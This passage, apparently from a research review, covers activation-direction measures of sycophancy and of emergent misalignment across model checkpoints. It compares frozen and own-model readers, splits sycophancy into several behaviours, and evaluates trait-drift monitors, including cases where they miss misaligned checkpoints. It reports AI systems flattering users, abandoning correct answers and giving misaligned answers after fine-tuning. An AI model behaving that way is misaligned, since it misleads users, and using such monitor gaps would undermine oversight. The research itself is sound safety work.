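
Here y_ref and y_new are the two checkpoints' responses to prompt x, and a_ref(x, y) is the reference model's average activation over response y. The average and standard deviation in the formula are over prompts. The numerator is the text-driven shift.

To find the weight-driven shift, both models read the new checkpoint's responses:

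weight-driven shift = average of {[a_new(x, y_new) − a_ref(x, y_new)] · u}

The text-driven and weight-driven shifts add up to the total drift. In the invented example, the average projections might look like this:

| | Reading the reference's responses | Reading the new checkpoint's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| New checkpoint | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The total drift is still 0.6, from 4.0 to 4.6. The text accounts for 0.2 of it and the weights for 0.4, and the frozen-reader shift is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1 standard deviations. The split depends on the order of the steps. Kumar and colleagues change the text first, but changing the weights first gives 0.5 for the weights and 0.1 for the text. When the two orders give very different splits, a developer should report both.

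The two readings can differ widely on a real model. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on its own replies, which a judge had selected because their approach was close to a human adviser's. They then scored it on the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters it can play. With the frozen reader, the new responses lay only about 0.06 standard deviations further from the assistant persona than the old ones, which would suggest that the model had kept its usual character. When the fine-tuned model read its own responses, the shift away was about 0.63 standard deviations, a noticeable change. Kumar and colleagues conclude that any claim that a model stays near the axis has to specify the reader.

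A weight-driven shift is harder to interpret. The model may have acquired a tendency that these prompts don't bring out, in which case the shift would be a useful warning. Or training may have moved the model's internal coordinates, so that the score changes even though the model's tendencies haven't. Kumar and colleagues warn that differences between checkpoints can include this second kind of change.

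They also found a hint that a weight-driven shift can reflect what a model has learned. The shift in the fine-tuned model above had a cosine of 0.39 with the shift produced in the original model by a prompt describing the adviser's approach, so training may have partly built that instruction into the weights. For a model they trained by reinforcement learning on advice quality alone, the cosine was 0.00. They did not remove the shared part to see whether behaviour changed, so this is only a resemblance. A developer who suspects a change of coordinates could run both checkpoints on text with no user in it, such as encyclopaedia articles. If the projection rises just as much on that text, the shift probably has little to do with sycophancy.

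This distinction also affects which token to score. At the last prompt token, both checkpoints have read the same text, so all the drift comes from the weights and a frozen reader would always measure zero drift. Nghiem and colleagues score this token, so the drift they measure comes only from the weights. Scores from response tokens mix drift from the weights with drift from the text unless the two are separated.

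A frozen reader needs only the new model's text, so it can also score writers whose activations are unavailable. Kumar and colleagues used one to score 1,652 replies written by people. This makes it a kind of automated judge that returns a projection instead of the rating an LLM judge would give. But it measures only what the reference model represents along u, so it would miss a new style of flattery that isn't represented there.

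### Whether an old direction still fits

A weight-driven shift is informative only if u still corresponds to sycophancy in the new checkpoint. The longest-range evidence comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who followed directions for four traits through 17 of the published checkpoints from across OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. They found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints could not write well enough to produce examples of the traits, so the directions may have formed sooner.

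These early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the ones from the end of pretraining. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes coming early. A cosine of 0.3 is low for measurement. If an activation moves one unit along the final direction, its score on the early direction rises by only 0.3, and movement orthogonal to the final direction could raise that score by more.

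Even so, the early directions steered the finished model. The earliest sycophancy direction raised the judge's score for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 4.7 points out of 100, and the one from the end of pretraining raised it by 7.1. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training inherits persona directions from pretraining. That seems right, but the early directions are much weaker substitutes for a current one. A direction extracted from the Instruct model itself had an effect of 20.1 points at the same strength.

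The behaviour behind a direction can also change between checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the passages used to extract each sycophancy direction for three features: validating emotions, avoiding direct disagreement and accepting a premise without challenge. Avoiding direct disagreement became steadily less common over OLMo's pretraining. Even when the extraction prompts are the same, two directions with the same name can therefore average over different mixtures of behaviour.

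Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, gave broadly similar results, but without that decline. Its directions changed less, but its first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, by which time much of the early change may have happened. Sycophancy directions from checkpoints in the first 1.3 trillion tokens raised the finished model's score by less than 9 points, while those from 4.2 trillion tokens onwards raised it by 21 to 30. Results between those points were erratic. The direction from one checkpoint raised the score by 30.5 points, and the direction from the next raised it by 0.2.

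Post-training is a closer comparison for a product update. OLMo's has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that training suppresses personas, including the sycophantic one, mainly at the DPO stage. They base this on how many points steering added to the judge's sycophancy score:

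| Model | Steering with its own direction | Steering with the direction from the end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +41.5 | +9.8 |
| After DPO | +26.1 | +7.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | +20.1 | +7.1 |

"Suppression" here means that the same steering adds less sycophancy than before. The figures are increases over each model's unsteered score, not projections, and they don't show whether DPO made the model less sycophantic in ordinary use. They may also be noisy. The effect of steering with each checkpoint's own direction fell from 36.2 points to 16.2 between the last two pretraining checkpoints in the sample, which is a larger drop than the one at DPO. Those two checkpoints are only about 50 billion tokens apart.

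Successive releases of a chatbot usually differ much less than the start and end of pretraining, so an old direction will probably fit better than a cosine of 0.3 suggests. A developer can check by extracting a direction from the new checkpoint and comparing it with the old one, or more directly by feeding both checkpoints the same set of flattering and plain responses. If the old direction separates flattering from plain responses about as well in the new checkpoint as in the reference, it still measures much the same thing. If not, the developer can still use the frozen-reader score, which relies only on the reference model's activations.

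## Which kind of sycophancy a direction measures

Scoring checkpoints on one sycophancy direction makes most sense if sycophancy is one trait. But experiments on open models suggest it is several behaviours, and a direction built from one of them can miss the others. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a range of behaviours and often define it differently, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*

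### Five behaviours

Suppose a user says their new café will cover its costs if it sells 200 cups of coffee a day, when it actually needs to sell 300. The replies below are invented.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | Endorses a claim that it would call false if asked neutrally | "Yes, 200 cups a day will cover your costs." |
| Genuine agreement | Endorses a true claim (if the figure really were 200) | "Yes, 200 cups a day will cover your costs." |
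| Sycophantic praise | Flatters the user, right or wrong | "You have a brilliant head for business." |
| Emotional validation | Endorses what the user feels | "It makes perfect sense to feel this excited." |
| Giving way under pushback | Drops a correct answer when the user objects | "You're right, I'm sorry. It's 200." |

Sycophantic and genuine agreement can be worded identically, so a reader has to know the facts to tell them apart. A model can also praise a user without agreeing with them, for example by calling them brilliant and then correcting a figure they gave.

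Praise and validation are harder to judge because there is no correct answer to check them against. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's qualities, performance or work, which excludes simple sympathy. Praise is sycophantic when it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. For example, enthusiastic praise for solving a simple sum is fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The paper's measure matched human labels with an AUROC of 0.919, while earlier metrics for validation and similar behaviour reached 0.763. Part of this gap may come from fitting the measure to labels by the same annotators, but the result still suggests that tests for validation are mediocre at detecting sycophantic praise.

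Researchers have paid less attention to emotional validation. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) notes that earlier classifications sort sycophancy by prompt, by topic or by what happens after a rebuttal, and overlook whether the model matches the user's feelings. Validation is also hard to separate from good behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a rating scale over four studies and found a link between sycophancy and empathy. It warns that the qualities that make a model seem warm may also make it sycophantic.

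### Agreement and praise inside the model

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the one-trait assumption in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They wrote prompts in which a user makes a claim about arithmetic or a simple fact, such as which country a city is in, and sorted the replies into a grid.

| | Reply is correct | Reply is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
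| Reply disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A model that agrees with a user's mistake may not know the right answer. To rule this out, the test included only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no view. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable one, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

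To study praise, they added a flattering sentence to some replies, whether or not the answer was correct. The user was introduced as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so praise for a question about 18 − 12 was very unlikely to be deserved. They then computed a direction for each behaviour by taking the difference between average activations at the end of the reply.

In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 at layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30. The early layers seem to represent only that the reply agrees with the user, while later ones also distinguish whether the user is right. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine when it used early layers, and 7% when it used late layers.

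The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Different directions could still affect the same behaviour, so they also steered along each one. These are the average changes across the layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, in percentage points:

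| Steering direction | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. In a further check, removing each behaviour's directions from the activations made that behaviour undetectable, while the others could still be detected in the later layers.

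This is good evidence that agreement and praise can vary independently, although the conditions favoured that result. The replies were short and followed templates. Because the experimenters inserted the compliments, the praise direction may represent the presence of a compliment more than a tendency to give one. Steering along it did make the model more flattering, but they measured this by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, which is very different from writing paragraphs of encouragement, as GPT-4o did.

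The agreement results were weaker on harder material. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen agreed with the user's mistake 50% of the time without steering, and strong steering in either direction only moved this to 45% or 53%. In longer conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made it stop challenging a false assumption about a quarter of a turn sooner. The agreement direction may also partly represent falsehood, because every sycophantic agreement in the grid is a false statement. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the direction relates to honesty.

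### Facts, opinions and pushback

Sycophantic agreement may itself need to be divided into types. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied how two open models respond to pushback. In each conversation, the user insisted either on a factual error that the assistant had just corrected or on an opinion that the assistant had declined to share. For each type of conversation, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns which direction best separates replies that gave in from replies that didn't. They then tested each probe on both types.

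| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC, trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Llama, the probe trained on facts was not much better than guessing when tested on opinions. Steering with Llama's opinion direction changed how often it gave way on opinions by up to 59 percentage points, but steering with its factual direction changed this by only 19. In Gemma, each direction worked about equally well on facts and opinions. One direction might cover both in one model but not in another, so a developer would have to check.

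Even the Gemma result may partly reflect a shared habit of apologising rather than a shared representation of sycophancy. Baez and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of the replies instead of activations, and it scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. In their examples, Gemma concedes with phrases such as "You're right to push back".

A direction can also capture more than sycophancy. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama 3 8B about each of 25 topics twice, with the user taking opposite sides. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and the reverse is following the user. Buchan computed a direction from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing, then added it at layer 8 of 32. Agreement on the sycophantic topics and agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, both started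 above 90%. The first fell by 89% and the second by only 14%.

The direction seems fairly specific to sycophancy when judged by steering alone. But activations for sycophantic and factual agreement projected onto it about equally, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97. A monitor using this direction could therefore give similar scores to a checkpoint that had become more willing to confirm true statements and one that had become more willing to confirm anything. The projections may be similar because Buchan pooled both kinds of agreement when computing the direction, and used an early layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds hardest to separate in the early layers.

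The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Agreement on sycophantic topics was 93% when the prompt told the model to talk like a friend having a casual conversation, but 5% with a neutral prompt. With the neutral prompt, even half the steering strength reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, so the apparent specificity depended on the prompt. Buchan could not test this specificity properly on a second model, Mistral 7B, because steering barely worked there.

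Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied where in a model to steer. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. The team asked two small models factual questions, disputed their answers, and counted how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. A probe on Gemma 3 4B's residual stream identified these changes with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect.

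| Share of correct answers that the model abandoned | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Llama, steering the residual stream did no better than a random push to the attention heads. The type of direction probably explains some of this failure, and the residual stream itself may not be a cause. Baez and colleagues steered the residual stream successfully in a larger Gemma 3 model, also for pushback, using a difference of averages instead of a probe's learned weights.

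Steering can keep a model's answer correct without changing its deferential tone. In one example, Gemma had correctly said that Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus, and the user doubted it. Without steering, the model apologised and switched to the wrong answer. With its attention heads steered, it still wrote "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", but then repeated the right answer. A test of factual sycophancy would count this reply as a success despite its deferential tone.

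### Modes of sycophancy

Sycophantic replies can also differ in the kind of character they suggest. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations involving social pressure and had it play three sycophantic characters. One was warm and wanted harmony, another was charming and wanted approval, and the third was anxious and wanted to avoid conflict. A balanced, honest character served as the baseline. An LLM judge identified the character from the replies 57.8% of the time, choosing from five options that included a blunt control. A linear probe on the activations separated the sycophantic characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

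The baseline's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoidant character in 84.7% of cases, but its written replies were most often closest to those of the approval-seeking one (54.2%). Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant internally but ingratiating in its replies. If so, a projection and a behavioural test could indicate different kinds of sycophancy in the same model.

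The percentages overstate the evidence for this. The activations came from the end of the prompt, after the model had read a different character description in each condition, so the probe may have been detecting the descriptions. In a check without descriptions, a probe still identified the mode 96.7% of the time, but the situations differed between modes, so it may have been detecting those differences instead. The baseline would also have been closest to one of the three sycophantic characters however honest it was. Its description, "thoughtful and balanced", may resemble "cautious" more than "energetic".

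Another finding may be more useful for monitoring. The three modes shared a main direction and differed only in smaller components, so a single direction could register all three without showing which one had increased.

### Different directions, similar effects

Role vectors show the opposite problem, in which several unrelated directions change the same behaviour. The Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested were nearly perpendicular to a purpose-built sycophancy vector, but had on average 68% of its effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen.

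On Gemma, the purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy, so its cosines with the three role vectors would have to be negative for it to work as a monitor. They were zero or slightly positive. Adding the Skeptic vector therefore left the sycophancy projection at that layer unchanged or raised it slightly, even as the model gave fewer sycophantic answers. A developer who watched only that projection would have missed the improvement. It is less clear whether sycophancy can also rise unnoticed in this way, because steering towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator did not reliably increase it.

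The 98% figure for Qwen is less reliable because even the purpose-built vector's effect was only about one standard deviation larger than the average for random vectors. The result also depends on the measure. The Judge vector reduced Qwen's preference for the sycophantic option by 1.70 on a logarithmic scale, close to the purpose-built vector's 1.97. But it reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector.

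All these figures come from multiple-choice questions about philosophy, so they provide little evidence about praise. In one of the team's examples, a user wrote as the philosopher John Locke. Gemma called it "an honor" to talk to him and agreed with his views. With the Skeptic vector added, it respectfully disagreed. Its recorded multiple-choice answer was the same both times, so the benchmark did not measure this obvious change.

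### What an agreement direction could miss in GPT-4o

GPT-4o's April update praised bad plans and endorsed users' doubts and anger, often when no fact was in dispute. The score on a direction built from factual agreement could barely change while those behaviours increased. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a cosine below 0.2 between the agreement and praise directions, so less than a fifth of a rise in praise would show up in the agreement score. They did not study emotional validation, so its overlap with agreement is unknown.

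The agreement score might have risen too, because training can change several behaviours at once. A reward for pleasing users might well increase agreement, praise and validation together. But the score would have risen only because agreement had increased. It would not detect an update that made the model more flattering without changing its factual answers.

Even with a praise direction, a developer could miss the problem because of the choice of test prompts. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. A developer who tested mainly with factual questions, which are the easiest to score for agreement, would see little praise.

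### A broader direction, or several

A direction extracted from a general description of sycophancy should cover more kinds of sycophancy than one extracted from factual questions. Chen and colleagues' pipeline starts from a general description, and the passages that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted with a similar method included emotional validation as well as avoidance of disagreement. There is also a mathematical reason to expect some coverage, since a difference of averages still overlaps with the underlying concepts when the labels mix several of them. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier work showing this and use it to explain why researchers could steer "sycophancy" in general before anyone had separated its parts.

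Broad coverage makes the score less sensitive to each part. Suppose that agreement and praise are perpendicular and that the extraction examples contain equal amounts of both. The broad direction then points halfway between them, and a change in only one is divided by √2:

| Change in the new checkpoint | Agreement score | Praise score | Broad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise rises by 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
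| Both rise by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Praise rises by 0.6, agreement falls by 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The broad direction works best when all the sycophantic behaviours get worse together. It fails when a developer has trained the model to stop endorsing false claims but the model has also become more flattering, because the two changes cancel out. Adding more behaviours to the direction makes the score less sensitive to a change in any one of them. If the direction combines five perpendicular behaviours in equal amounts, a rise of 0.6 in one of them raises the score by 0.6/√5, or about 0.27. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the standard error was 0.16, so a drift that small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

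Separate directions for agreement, praise, validation and giving way would prevent opposite changes in these behaviours from cancelling out, and would show which behaviour had changed. They would also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent scores had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, so a developer would need a stricter threshold for each.

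Another option is to build sycophancy out of more general traits. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) propose combining directions from a six-trait model of human personality. One combination adds flexibility and liveliness and subtracts fairness, which they expect to produce enthusiastic flattery. In their preliminary results on small models, the sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. They had not yet tested whether any combination changes behaviour. The similarity to extraversion could also mean that their sycophantic examples were livelier in tone, in which case a cheerful but honest checkpoint would score as more sycophantic.

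## How well projections track behaviour after supervised fine-tuning

Researchers can test a persona direction directly by fine-tuning a model on data that should change its character, measuring how far its activations move along the direction, and checking whether its answers change too. Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they introduced persona vectors. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), their vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) also credits them with connecting shifts in activations to changes in behaviour caused by training. The most detailed later test concerns emergent misalignment rather than sycophancy.

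### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then gave disturbing answers, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

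Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case because researchers can produce it on demand and measure it with a standard set of questions. It also changes a model's character broadly, as the GPT-4o update did. But a monitor that detects a model recommending crimes may not detect one flattering someone's business plan, because the two behaviours are very different.

Some evidence suggests that persona directions help cause emergent misalignment, which would explain why projections can track it. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in its activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing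 random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so part of the reduction in misalignment may have come from preventing that learning.

### One direction against seven

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. To calibrate their monitor, they trained each model on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary maths problems. They then tested it on runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly false professional advice,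 and number sequences with sinister associations. They did each test run three times, with 13 checkpoints per run, which gave 468 test checkpoints across the four models.

At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The team labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 checkpoints. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint needs at least five misaligned answers to be labelled dangerous, so a single answer can change the label of a checkpoint near the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final checkpoint of each of the 36 test runs, and its grades gave the same label as GPT-4o's in every case.

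The monitor used the drift along seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each model, the team fitted a regression that predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. For comparison, they fitted the same kinds of regression to the drift along a single "evil" persona direction, built with Chen and colleagues' published prompts.

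| What the regression used | Type of regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | Safe checkpoints flagged (of 251) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait drifts | Random forest | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.989 |
| Seven trait drifts | Ridge | 36 (16.6%) | 53 (21.1%) | 0.936 |
| "Evil" drift | Random forest | 32 (14.7%) | 21 (8.4%) | 0.932 |
| "Evil" drift | Ridge | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) | 0.939 |
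| Overall size of the drift | Random forest | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) | 0.763 |

Ridge regression predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can learn that a drop in harmlessness matters more when honesty has dropped too. The paper's main comparison is between the best seven-trait monitor and the "evil" monitor that did best on the calibration data. Their miss rates, 1.8% and 3.7% respectively, are too uncertain to separate the two, but the seven-trait monitor has a clearly lower false alarm rate, at 2.0% compared with 25.5%.

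A single number predicts behaviour less well than the seven separate drifts because two checkpoints with the same score must get the same prediction, even if they behave differently. For Llama, Nghiem and colleagues combined the seven drifts into one score by finding the mixture that varied most across the calibration runs. This score mainly reflected lower harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. A run trained on insecure code and a run trained on false professional advice both scored about 0.49, but the first gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the second 29.2%. No threshold on the combined score could classify both correctly, whereas the random forest could distinguish them because their individual drifts differed.

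The number of directions is only part of the explanation, though. With ridge regression, seven drifts ranked checkpoints no better than the "evil" drift alone. The choice of traits also mattered. When the team replaced the seven traits with qualities such as humour, warmth and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. Honesty alone missed 2.8%, so one well-chosen direction can miss almost as few dangerous checkpoints as seven. The "evil" direction was also at some disadvantage, because the team measured it on 20 prompts instead of 115.

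It is hard to know which direction to choose, because the ranking of traits by usefulness in one model had almost no relation to the ranking in another (the typical correlation was 0.04). Measuring several traits makes a developer less likely to rely on the wrong one.

Sycophancy was among the three least useful traits for the monitor in every model. When the team dropped traits one at a time, sycophancy was the second to go, after confidence, and a monitor using the remaining five still missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints. This is little evidence about whether the sycophancy direction measures sycophancy, because the monitor was predicting which checkpoints were dangerous. In a side experiment, the team fine-tuned models on a sycophancy dataset, but they report only misalignment rates and truthfulness test scores for those runs. They also compared the monitor with a second behavioural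 test, which had 20 prompts for each of the seven traits, and the two agreed on 96.4% of checkpoints. The test score is an average over all seven traits, so a model could become much more sycophantic and barely change it.

### Timing, harmless drift and calibration

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 16 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm at the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. The monitor's advantage is that it needs no generated answers and no judge.

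Harmless training can also move a model a long way along these directions. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless sports stories, had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious version of each, and trained models on one version or the other. In Llama and Qwen, the safety-conscious stories caused 72% and 65% as much drift as the reckless ones, while misaligned answers stayed below 1%. The seven-trait monitor was still fairly accurate overall. It flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, but in Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

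Safe and dangerous checkpoints were harder to tell apart after longer training. In runs on 5,000 ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the combined score flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, though all were safe. When the alarm also used the number of training steps, it flagged nearly none of them and still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice. Adding more directions did not always help here, as a simple classifier that used the step count and all seven drifts flagged 95% of Llama's safe checkpoints.

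A monitor also needs examples of the failure it is supposed to detect. When the team left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested the monitor on medical advice runs, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen and Gemma and 85% of those in Llama. The strong main result may therefore depend on the medical advice in the calibration data being similar to the financial and professional advice in the test data. But close similarity does not seem essential. When the calibration data included the reckless sports stories but no harmful advice, the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports stories, it missed 68%, and the calibration data for three of the four models then contained almost no dangerous examples. A developer who wanted a similar monitor for sycophancy would need several past checkpoints already known to be sycophantic.

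### When the thresholds stop working

A monitor calibrated in one setting often failed in another. The table gives results for the seven-trait random forest.

| New setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% | Not needed |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 16.4%, after recalibrating on that model |
| Same four models, full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 8.9%, with a lower threshold |
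| A model already misaligned at the start | 100% | No reliable setting found |

After full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, the seven drifts still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the alarm threshold was too high. This may be because drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within ten steps with full fine-tuning, so the same amount of drift no longer corresponded to the same amount of misalignment. The 8.9% figure is optimistic because the team chose the lower threshold using the test results.

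The failure on the already misaligned model is more serious. A model that starts out misaligned and stays that way may show hardly any drift. When recalibrated for this case, the monitor flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%.

### When the score has the wrong sign

Even the sign of the drift can be misleading. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They varied LoRA's rank, which sets how many weights it adds, and measured whether the model's activations moved towards a misalignment direction (a positive cosine).

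| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine between the drift and the direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.75% or less | −0.10 |

The projection seems to follow behaviour closely, but these measurements used the same answers from which Drake and Eberstadt had built the direction. They repeated the measurements on 200 of the original model's answers to unrelated questions. The cosine was then between −0.03 and −0.08 for every LoRA rank and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. The methods still differed, but the sign had reversed. A developer who treated any negative drift as safe would have approved the model that gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time. Comparing each model with one trained on secure code would have been more informative, because the insecure-code model still scored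 higher than its control.

A score can also rise without a change in behaviour. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's five repetitions of the rank-32 training, the drift along the misalignment direction was 6.6, against 2.0 for the control, yet both models gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time. The model may have acquired a tendency that the eight test questions did not bring out, or the drift may have been too small to affect its answers.

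Their results also suggest that misalignment can develop without relying much on this direction. When they steered Qwen2.5-32B away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. Random steering caused no such rise. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that removing persona directions prevented misalignment, although the two experiments differed in model size, training method and intervention. If training can produce misalignment in more than one way, a projection onto one direction may miss some cases.

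### Reassurance and sycophancy in OLMo

Kumar and colleagues studied behaviour closer to GPT-4o's. They had an LLM judge sort replies to their advice requests into five types. A "Healer" reply supports the person and respects their judgement, while an "Enabler" reply comforts them without respecting their judgement, for example by accepting a claim they have no evidence for. A "Stoic" reply challenges them constructively, a "Doomer" reply is harsh without being useful, and a "Technician" reply is neutral and practical.

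Across the released checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, the share of Healer replies was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after preference training and 74.0% in the final model. These figures come from judged replies, not projections, so we can't tell from them whether a sycophancy score would have risen at the same points.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the same family of checkpoints. One counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and another counted how often it sided with the user's stated opinion. The third measured social sycophancy, such as validating feelings and accepting the user's framing, but it also measured reassurance, which can be good advice.

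| OLMo-3-7B | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer replies (GPT-5.4-nano as judge) | 26.9% | 70.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Healer replies (Gemma as judge) | 4.4% | 27.0% | 43.0% | 37.2% |
| Enabler replies (GPT-5.4-nano as judge) | 40.8% | 20.8% | 13.6% | 15.1% |
| Enabler replies (Gemma as judge) | 72.4% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 46.9% |
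| Abandons a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

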